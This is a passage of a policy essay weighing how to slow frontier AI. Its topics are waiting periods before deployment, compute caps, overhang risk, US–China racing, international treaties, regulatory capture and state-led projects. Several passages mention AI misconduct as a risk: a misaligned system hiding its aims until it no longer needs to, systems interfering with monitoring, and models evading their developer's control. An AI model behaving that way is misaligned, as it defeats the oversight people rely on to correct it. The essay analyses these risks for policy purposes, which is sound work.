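The two sets of figures for waiting periods differ mainly because they measure delays to different milestones. Full automation of AI research comes first, then automation of nearly all white-collar work, then superintelligence. Later milestones are delayed more because more generations of models have gone through a waiting period by then. The results are consistent with each other, but they don't independently confirm each other, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

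Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might try to improve its models in steps too small to trigger the rule. Wang would close this loophole by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up to a covered one. The start date is a harder problem because no such law exists yet. The 14-day figures assume that a developer keeps to the wait throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

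Lifland says his results are medians of wide distributions. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast AI would progress without any rule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that full automation of AI research would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it. They had revised their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. At that rate, a company that lost all AI help for 60 days would lose about 25 days of progress. A waiting period takes away only the newest model, so it would currently delay progress even less. Most of the delay in the forecasts must therefore come later, when AI does much more of the research.

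In *AI Takeoff*, Bodkin (2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. The first is judging which small experiments will work at a larger scale, which AI can practise because it soon sees the results. The second is judging whether a higher score reflects a real improvement, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model gives June 2027 as the date when AI could do nearly all white-collar work. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date is February 2029. Changing this one assumption therefore moves the date by 20 months, at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait.

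The estimate for the compute cap is rougher because Larsen and Dean are not confident in the details of their proposal, and a percentage cap weakens as companies buy more chips. Bodkin says computing nearly triples each year in the AI Futures Project's model, growing by about 180%. At that rate, 15% of a company's computing would equal 64% of what it had at the start after about 17 months. A legislature could lower the percentage each year or cap the absolute amount instead.

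*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, argues that a cap on R&D compute slows research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment has larger long-term benefits. It favours using both if politics allows.

### Is a year or two enough?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers could now put extra time to good use. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could learn little from them about the risks of agency and deception. Current models do show these problems, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that gaining even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

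Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's own proposals would not gain that much time. If their two results lay on a straight line, a one-year delay would require a wait of roughly six months. The true relationship may be different, but this estimate suggests that the agency in Amodei's plan would need to use its power to lengthen the wait. Lifland and colleagues' nine-month wait would come closer to Amodei's goal than his own starting figure would.

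Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gives several reasons why it could take so long. A capable, misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so researchers could not rely on finding failures and fixing them one at a time. Developers might also have to stop several times to redo training or change a model's design. And some safety methods might always make training slower, just as seat belts and airbags make cars more expensive.

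Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. He is more hopeful if many trustworthy AI systems can help with the research, which might then take a few years. But developers would first have to make those systems trustworthy, which is part of the problem the research is meant to solve.

The disagreement is about how quickly safety research reduces risk. The figures below are illustrative, and each column assumes a different length of time for research to halve the remaining risk.

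| Extra time | Risk halves every 6 months | Risk halves every 2 years | Risk halves every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 37% lower | 11% lower | 2% lower |
| 1 year | 75% lower | 29% lower | 7% lower |
| 2 years | 94% lower | 50% lower | 13% lower |
| 10 years | Almost eliminated | 97% lower | 50% lower |

Amodei's claim fits the first column or perhaps the second, while Kokotajlo's fits the second or third. Nobody has measured the true rate. Even in the middle column, though, gaining four months is useful if the danger is large, and a reduction of 11% would be an unusually good result for a rule that lets companies keep selling their products. Delay also does harm, including the deaths of people whom earlier medical advances would have saved.

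Extra time is also more useful at some points than at others. If the best safety research requires studying very capable models, a month gained just before superintelligence could be more useful than a month gained today. That favours a waiting period, which mostly slows development in its later stages. A compute cap slows development sooner, which is better if governments need time to negotiate or if progress turns out to be faster than expected.

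### The danger of a faster jump later

A pause may stop companies from training more capable models while chip factories and data centres continue to expand. When the pause ends, companies could use all the extra computing at once, and AI might then advance faster than it would have without the pause. Researchers call this stored potential an overhang. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, the speed of the later jump depends on how large each overhang is and how quickly developers can use it up. Leicht similarly objects that halting progress and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

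Kokotajlo expects that if an agreement not to automate AI research collapsed after some years, companies would start again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. At growth of 180% a year, a tenfold increase would take a little over two years and a hundredfold increase about four and a half.

The objection is much weaker against short delays. Four months of growth at that rate would add only about 40% to the world's computing. The objection's strength also depends on what the rule restricts. Wang would let a model's training continue during the wait, partly because better algorithms would accumulate unused under a training ban. Under a compute cap, the chips are already running, so Larsen and Dean's example company could more than quadruple its capabilities research almost immediately if the cap ended. A government could reduce this danger by lifting the cap gradually.

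A pause could still help even if AI capabilities jumped faster once it ended, because people might by then know much more about alignment and have better security and monitoring. The worst case is a pause that produces little safety research and ends suddenly after a long build-up of chips.

### How much can one country slow down?

A national law can slow all of a country's developers at once, but it does not bind foreign rivals. For the United States, the main concern is China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In formal models of racing, a small lead gives developers a reason to neglect safety.

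Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a new rule delays its companies by a year. If Chinese companies keep their original pace, they will be six months ahead when the year is over. But if half of the American delay also slows China, the American lead will shrink by only six months and the two countries will end up level. In general:

longest delay before losing the lead = lead ÷ (1 − share of the delay that also affects the rival)

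This share is probably well above zero. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese developers learn from American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. They can also steal algorithms or whole models. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Kokotajlo has concluded that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

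Estimates of the American lead over China depend on what is counted. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much AI computing as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far more than a few months, and concludes that international coordination is probably required. But Parrack thinks pacing might slow the United States only slightly overall, or not at all. As AI does more of the research, a country with more computing can run more AI researchers and experiments, so it could give up some time and catch up later.

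Parrack considers three ways this could fail: China might pool its computing while American companies could not, export controls might stop working, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The first matters a great deal under a compute cap. If China put 64% of its computing into capabilities research, like the uncapped company in Larsen and Dean's example, and American companies put in 15%, the United States, with nine times China's computing, would still do about twice as much of this research. But if four American companies shared the American computing equally and China pooled its own in one project, each company would do only about half as much as the Chinese project. The American advantage would help in a race only if someone could pool the companies' computing, which might itself require government action.

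Export controls protect the American lead in computing, which makes it easier for the United States to slow down, but they may also make China less willing to negotiate a lasting slowdown. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking coordination with China on safety. In their debate for Patel, by contrast, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty is needed for superintelligence to go well.

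### Plan A: slow down together

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out the most detailed proposal for an international slowdown. In "Plan A", the scenario the project wants to see, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms-control deal that would let both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

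*A short summary of AI 2040* explains that both countries would first declare their computing infrastructure, then pause all new training. Inspectors would check that data centres were only running existing models, which is easier than judging what kind of training is taking place. After long negotiations, training would resume under a policy called total research transparency. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups can check their work. Conversations with customers would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and no single global regulator would be needed.

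Transparency is supposed to let safety researchers everywhere learn from each other's work and let a government see whether a foreign company is doing something dangerous. It would also help other companies and countries catch up, which the authors want because they fear that a few companies or leaders might otherwise gain overwhelming power.

Plan A expects verification to be affordable. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. A secret project might use smuggled chips, but the team thinks it would have too few to keep up with the public projects. Model weights stay secret under the plan because a covert project that obtained a capable model could get around its shortage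 of chips. In the scenario's default forecast, it takes only two months to go from AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence.

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* also finds workable ways to verify AI agreements, and argues that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less worrying for national security. But it warns that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, would face severe political obstacles. Plan A avoids most of that problem by focusing on data centres.

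A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement objects that someone could still discover and publish a much more efficient algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict the spread of new research, which is nearly the opposite of total transparency. Kokotajlo is open to stricter measures but worries that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Other participants noted that Plan A already tries to slow progress in algorithms. They added that if both governments secretly knew of such an algorithm, either could run it without the other finding out. The objection is less serious if important discoveries require large experiments, because controlling data centres would then also control most algorithmic progress.

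Plan A's most unusual feature is its answer to the overhang. China and America would both keep building data centres during the agreement, so each would need to know that the other could not use them in a race if the deal failed. The scenario puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would destroy its own chips rather than let that happen. Alternatively, each country might hold a switch that disables the other's chips.

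Relying on governments to destroy their own new computing may be the plan's weakest point. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37, and AI and robots produce most of what people consume. A government that destroyed its new computing would therefore destroy much of its own economy. It might well refuse, and the other side would know that. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, thinks building more data centres is a good idea only if fast growth has large benefits and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. Another participant in the discussion suggested restricting the supply of computing instead, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

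The authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. They expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Even if Plan A happened, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

A stricter option, which the AI Futures Project calls "Plan S", is the *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposed by researchers at MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of more capable general AI until it could proceed safely. People could keep using existing AI systems.

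The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. It would permit runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. To enforce these limits, governments would track AI chips, monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and check how owners used their chips. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban responds to the worry about efficient algorithms, but it is the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre. Inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

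The AI Futures Project regards the treaty as a serious alternative. It would prefer a full halt if the deal were likely to last and more capable models would add more danger than insight for safety researchers. If the deal were likely to collapse, it would rather use the time to advance carefully, and it thinks a full halt could plausibly fall apart within about a decade. It cites the START nuclear treaties, which lasted around thirty years. Thirty years is still far longer than the few months a waiting period would provide, so even a temporary treaty could be worth having as long as its end didn't set off a worse race.

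### Could governments leave it too late?

A slowdown may become harder to impose the longer governments wait. According to the proposed treaty, the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but advances in AI could make it less effective. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If efficiency tripled every year, then in about two years a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes 10²⁵ today. Governments would have to lower the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, which are more numerous and easier to hide. Governments also can't recall every copy of a model once its developer publishes the weights.

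The political obstacles may grow too. Companies with more capable models will probably have more money and influence, and AI development will be harder to restrain if the economy depends on it. In the worst case, misaligned systems could interfere with the research, monitoring or decisions that a slowdown requires.

If Lifland and colleagues are right that the first milestone will arrive in 2027, a waiting period that took effect in 2028 would come too late to delay it. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order a temporary pause now with little preparation, for instance by requiring companies to use all their computing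 power to serve customers.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave much more time to build institutions and political support. One argument against pausing too early, from the subtitle of his debate with Kokotajlo, is that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause with weak public support might be brief, and its failure could make the next one harder to arrange.

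Preparation is easier to justify than an immediate pause because it is useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. Audited computing records, for example, would let a government enforce a waiting period or a cap soon after passing one, and would give American and Chinese negotiators a tested method to start from. If progress were slow, the main loss would be the cost of the audits.

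## Could regulation make the danger worse?

The case for approval schemes, waiting periods and compute caps depends on governments using their power over AI to make it safer. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), who writes about economics and technological progress, argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that they probably wouldn't. He agrees that AI companies may put the world at risk, but he thinks more government involvement would hold back the useful applications of AI and leave the most dangerous ones alone, or even speed them up.

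His reasoning goes like this:

- Governments neglect harms that fall abroad or after the next election, and nearly all the harm from a global catastrophe would fall there.
- Governments compete militarily, so they will push AI forward for their own purposes whatever rules they impose on companies.
- Governments favour small, well-organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, over everyone else.
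- Regulation would therefore restrict civilian use while states kept training larger models, and those models could still be misaligned.

In terms of C × M × E, regulation would lower C only a little. M and E could rise if governments were less interested in safety techniques than companies are, or less skilled at using them.

### Are governments more short-sighted than companies?

Tabarrok points to public debt and climate change as evidence that governments neglect the future. When a commenter on his essay objected that companies care only about the next quarter's profit, Tabarrok replied that asset prices give owners a reason to look further ahead. A farmer about to retire has a reason not to run down the soil, because the farm would then sell for less, while a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell.

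The farm example works because the damage stays on the farm and a buyer can test the soil. Investors can't easily tell whether a model is misaligned, and most of the harm from losing control of it would fall on people who own no shares in the company. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. That is about 1% of the cost of 10 million deaths at the value per life that American regulators use. So share prices can make a company patient but still leave it too careless with other people's lives. Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but says the real question is whether governments can reliably improve them.

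Governments have occasionally acted together against a distant, global harm. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 expected the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066, long after the politicians who signed the treaty had left office. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were available. Few companies make frontier AI either, but it has no cheap substitute.

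Tabarrok also wrote in April 2024 that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment. Within 18 months, California's SB 53 proved him wrong by explicitly addressing models that evade their developer's control. He had some reason for pessimism at the time. When Altman testified to the Senate in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning about a threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

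### Would armies carry on regardless?

Armies already use AI, and Tabarrok cites autonomous drones in Ukraine and Israel and the US military's contracts with technology companies. But regulating companies and building military AI are separate choices, and leaving companies alone would not stop a defence ministry from starting its own project. As another commenter on the essay pointed out, anyone who wants to keep governments from doing bad work on AI needs a law that forbids it.

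Rules on companies can also slow military AI, because armies get much of their AI from companies. How much they slow it depends on what they restrict.

| Rule | Effect on civilian use | Effect on military use | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may use a released model | Restricts it | None | Very little |
| Approval before public release | Delays it | None, if the state gets early access | Little, unless lost sales reduce research |
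| Waiting period or compute cap for companies | Delays better models | Slows it where armies rely on companies | Slows it |
| The same limits for companies and state projects | Delays better models | Slows it | Slows it |

Tabarrok's prediction fits the top two rows well but is much less convincing for rules on development itself. Suppose, for illustration, that over ten years there is a 45% chance that a company builds a system able to escape control, and an independent 10% chance that a state project does. C is then 1 − 0.55 × 0.90, or about 50%. A rule that halved the companies' chance would lower C to about 30%. To cancel that reduction, the state project's chance would have to rise from 10% to about 36%, which seems unlikely if the project depends on research that the rule has slowed. A smaller rise could still increase the overall risk if the state project were much less careful.

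### What nuclear history shows

Tabarrok's main precedent is nuclear technology. He argues that governments regulated it strictly but still raced to build the most dangerous weapons in history while cracking down on civilian use, and that the nuclear power industry is now "worse than stagnant".

The dates show that regulating power stations did not cause the arms race. According to official US figures, the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. Most American reactors started up between 1970 and 1990, and many of the strictest safety rules came in the 1970s or after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. When the stockpile was growing fastest, the Atomic Energy Commission built the weapons and both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics thought the commission was too easy on the industry, and Congress split it up in 1974.

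Regulation only partly explains why nuclear power stalled in the United States. J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe a slump in reactor orders that began in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, as inflation raised costs and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Eash-Gates and colleagues (*Joule*, 2020) found that factors such as labour supervision contributed over half of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. France built both dozens of reactors and a nuclear arsenal, so a country doesn't have to choose between nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

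Tabarrok is right that civilian rules did not stop governments from arming. Governments limited weapons through separate agreements, which worked better than he suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stockpile fell from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to about 12,200 in early 2025. The end of the Cold War explains much of that fall. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

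The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is hard to measure because the countries most willing to sign were probably those that didn't want the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this and still found that the treaty reduced the spread of weapons. The historian Francis Gavin gives more credit to American pressure, including alliances, sanctions and threats of force. In both explanations, governments restrain other governments, which Tabarrok's argument barely allows for.

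Controls on civilian nuclear technology were also meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten controls on what they sold. The comparison with AI is imperfect because nuclear weapons came before nuclear power stations, whereas companies now lead in AI and armies buy from them, but if anything this difference makes controls on companies more important.

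### Did environmental review block clean energy?

The other precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or approve them. Tabarrok sees the success of the environmental movement that won this law as a reasonable upper limit on what AI safety campaigners could achieve. He argues that NEPA now obstructs clean energy, exempts some oil and gas work but not solar or wind farms, and costs a green start-up far more than Shell.

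There is good evidence for much of this. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. Bennon and Wilson (2023) studied lawsuits over large infrastructure projects and found that nearly two-thirds of the solar projects that needed a full statement ended up in court, the highest rate of any type of project. SunZia, a power line to carry wind energy from New Mexico, took about 17 years to get final federal approval. Congress did make environmental review easier for some oil and gas drilling in 2005.

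However, Tabarrok overstates the contrast. The Department of Energy has exempted some small solar and wind projects since 2011, and most solar and wind farms stand on private land, where NEPA often doesn't apply. The legal scholar David Adelman found that fewer than 5% of the solar and wind farms built between 2010 and 2021 needed a full federal review. NEPA is probably a larger obstacle to power lines, which often have to cross federal land.

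The same movement also won the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2011 that the act's 1990 amendments would bring benefits of about $2 trillion in 2020, at a cost of $65 billion. Much of the difference comes from how the two laws are designed. The Clean Air Act limits pollution, while NEPA requires a study and lets an agency approve a harmful project after a proper study, so opponents of any project can sue over the paperwork. An AI law that required long risk reports but set no limits could likewise delay careful companies without stopping a dangerous model.

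Two later events further support Tabarrok's view. Congress did not set firm deadlines for NEPA reviews until 2023, 53 years after the law took effect. In July 2025, the Interior Department began requiring its Secretary's office to sign off on a wide range of wind and solar decisions, which allowed officials hostile to clean energy to hold it back through permitting. A future government could likewise use its power over AI approvals against companies it disliked.

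### Two charges of regulatory capture

AI companies are a small, well-organised group, so they could come to control their regulator. In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge against Amodei's November 2026 proposals, objecting that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses making many small, customised models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

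Sacks also predicted that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval, and called it "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Big chains probably find those rules easier to follow, but the public is still better off with the rules than without them.

Whether the complaint about small firms holds depends on who has to comply. Amodei told his critics that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or training costs. Even the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-Five Theses on AI*, which calls most proposed AI regulation ill-conceived or premature, says that testing and disclosure rules for training runs costing over $100 million are neither regulatory capture nor a meaningful barrier to entry. Sacks has a better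 point about large companies outside the AI industry. A bank could easily exceed a threshold based on total revenue while doing very little AI development. Anthropic's June framework mostly avoids this by counting only revenue from AI and spending on AI research. Exemptions could also leave out small models that anyone can download and modify, which worry safety advocates.

Dave Karpf worries that Amodei's plan would bring too little government power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could drop them when they got in its way. He mainly criticizes the proposal for embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if evaluators earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if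 they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

Amodei's model for embedded evaluators is the banking supervisor who works inside a bank. Karpf points out that the law requires bank supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Amodei's November proposals would partly address this by making evaluators mandatory and letting a government block training. But legal power isn't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems.

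These two kinds of capture would affect the risk of losing control differently. If Sacks is right, regulation would leave fewer developers. That would hurt customers and concentrate power, but it might give the remaining companies more time for safety work. If Karpf is right, the public would believe that someone independent was checking the models when nobody was. That is worse for safety, because a reassured government is less likely to act.

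The critics may have interests of their own. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks, who has extensive AI investments, of steering policy to benefit the industry. Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, similarly argues that the general principles of common law work better than rules written for one technology, which tend to entrench established companies. Common law may well work better for ordinary harms, but no court could make a company pay for a permanent loss of control.

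### Making capture harder

The simplest protection is to separate evaluators' pay from the companies they assess. Each developer could pay a levy into a public fund, and a government body could hire and assign the evaluators. A hundred evaluators at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 0.15% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in August. Barring evaluators from joining a company for, say, two years after assessing it would weaken the other incentive Karpf describes, but also make recruitment harder.

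In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that rules based on evaluating models and fixing the problems found were at high risk of regulatory capture, and could end up exempting the large companies that most need restraint. He liked the idea of a pause partly because its simplicity would make it harder to corrupt.

In a Lawfare discussion, Matt Perault, who works on AI policy for a venture capital firm, agreed that a start-up might avoid growing if crossing a threshold would suddenly bring heavy regulation. He added that some AI start-ups attract large investments from the beginning because computing is expensive. Duties that increase gradually with spending on AI would reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold.

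Laws also shouldn't lock in today's safety methods. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes the general point that anyone proposing a rule should look for ways it could backfire. If a law required one particular training method and researchers later found a safer one, companies might have to keep using the worse method or wait for permission to change. M would then be higher than without the law. Requiring evidence that a method works, and making legislators renew the law every few years, would reduce this danger.

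### Relocation and secrecy

Strict rules in one country could push AI development into another. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that investment and talent would go to places whose rules encourage AI development. In one survey, 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But Britain had no comprehensive AI law, and the evidence submitted with the survey put more emphasis on shortages of capital and skilled staff. The legal scholar Anu Bradford likewise blames Europe's technology gap mainly on its capital markets, bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and labour laws.

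Frontier developers would find it harder to move abroad than most start-ups would, because they need enormous data centres and American export controls restrict where the best chips can go. Those that moved would still face rules that depend on where a company sells, such as the EU's, but these rules constrain a developer much less if it keeps its best model for internal use.

Secrecy is therefore the more serious concern. Kokotajlo, who opposes general calls for more AI regulation, proposed targeted disclosure rules in his exchange with Tabarrok. Companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project to build human-level AI. They would also have to publish what goals and limits each system is supposed to have and why they believe it has them. Outsiders would then at least know if a company's only argument was that it had seen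 no sign of deception.

Tabarrok answered that even specific advocacy can backfire, as he thinks it did with NEPA. Campaigns for one sensible rule can also spread a general fear of AI that helps politicians pass bad rules. This is a reasonable warning about letting officials approve or block AI projects, but it applies less to public reporting, which gives them much less power to favour or punish anyone. Disclosure rules can still cause long delays when opponents can sue over them, as NEPA did, so a reporting law should not make a company wait for approval of its report.

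A reporting law would also need clear definitions. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends heavily on one definition, and uncertainty about its scope could keep regulators from learning what they need to know. A company could still lie, so a government would need whistleblowers and audits of computing to check its reports.

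AI companies already disclose some information without a law requiring it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published measures of how well their models predict text. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these measures could help governments or companies pace development. He is more doubtful about Patel's stricter proposal to make companies release a model before using it for their own research, because he fears the incentives would be "too perverse". VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Under Patel's rule, a company with such a model would have to stop using it for research or release it anyway. Public reporting would reveal the model's abilities without giving anyone else access to it.

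### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Sacks also argues that regulation would handicap the United States against China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to win an AI race makes sense only if a faster country can keep its lead, regulation slows a country down substantially, and getting ahead without safeguards makes it more secure.

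Abiri cites evidence that leads in AI disappear quickly. In Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had far more AI computing power and attracted almost 12 times as much private investment in 2024. Published research, leaked models and researchers changing jobs all help rivals catch up.

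This evidence is almost two years old. It also may not apply once AI does most AI research, because a country with more computing power could then extend its lead. But that lead would depend on AI systems improving each other with little human checking, which is when safeguards matter most.

Abiri also argues that good regulation need not slow companies much. After Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and set deadlines for its reviews, the median review time eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. In Britain, a scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut authorisation time by 40%. China, which would supposedly benefit from American regulation, has itself required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and one assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

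Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Abiri treats a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, but the 57% who said clear rules would drive growth were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. Abiri also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Almost ten months is still a long wait for an AI model. The examples suggest that a well-funded regulator could avoid the queues Sacks predicts, but they don't help defend a waiting period or a compute cap, because those rules are meant to slow companies down.

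The case for rules that deliberately slow development therefore depends mainly on whether racing without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri thinks it makes a country less safe, because rivals soon acquire the same dangerous capabilities and each country has less time to learn how to control its own systems. This argument is more persuasive for loss of control than for ordinary weapons. Countries can usually control the weapons they build, but a misaligned AI system may first harm the country that won the race to build it.

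Abiri's evidence also supports part of Tabarrok's argument. China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 draft rules, apparently to help its AI industry. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI in 2025, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. If governments abandon safety rules whenever a rival seems close, even a good rule may not last long enough to be useful. A rule in a statute has a better chance of surviving a scare about China, because repealing it takes a vote in Congress, while a president can cancel an executive order in a day.

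## Would a government-led project be safer?

A government that doubts it can make companies follow its rules could build the most advanced AI itself. Officials who wanted more time for safety could then take it without having to force a company to. But no regulator would oversee the government's own work. Whether this would be safer depends partly on the form the project takes.

### Four forms of state-led development

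Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of existing companies. It need not reduce competition, since a government could own two companies and leave them racing each other. A merged national project would put the companies' staff, chips and models under one leadership. The state could instead reserve the largest training runs for itself and let private companies build products on the resulting models. In a multinational project, several governments would share ownership and control.

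| Form | Rival developers at home | Who could order a stop? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised companies | As many as before, unless the state merges them | The government, as owner | The companies may keep racing |
| One merged project | None | The government | Few skilled outsiders to check it |
| State monopoly on the largest runs | None in training, many in products | The government, for new models | Companies may make a released model more dangerous |
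| Multinational project | None among the members | The members, under agreed voting rules | Slow to negotiate, and non-members may race |

The United States might be able to merge AI development into one project without buying anything. The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of scarce materials. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a state project could use these powers to take over the chips needed for frontier training, which would effectively ban private frontier runs. It is contested whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

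A multinational monopoly has a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs before inspections began, but America wanted inspections first, and the plan failed. Rivals have shared less threatening technology. The United States, China and Russia are members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, though in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research operations to 2034. Such delays would matter less for an AI project meant to go slowly, but countries outside it might not wait.

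### How far the US government has gone

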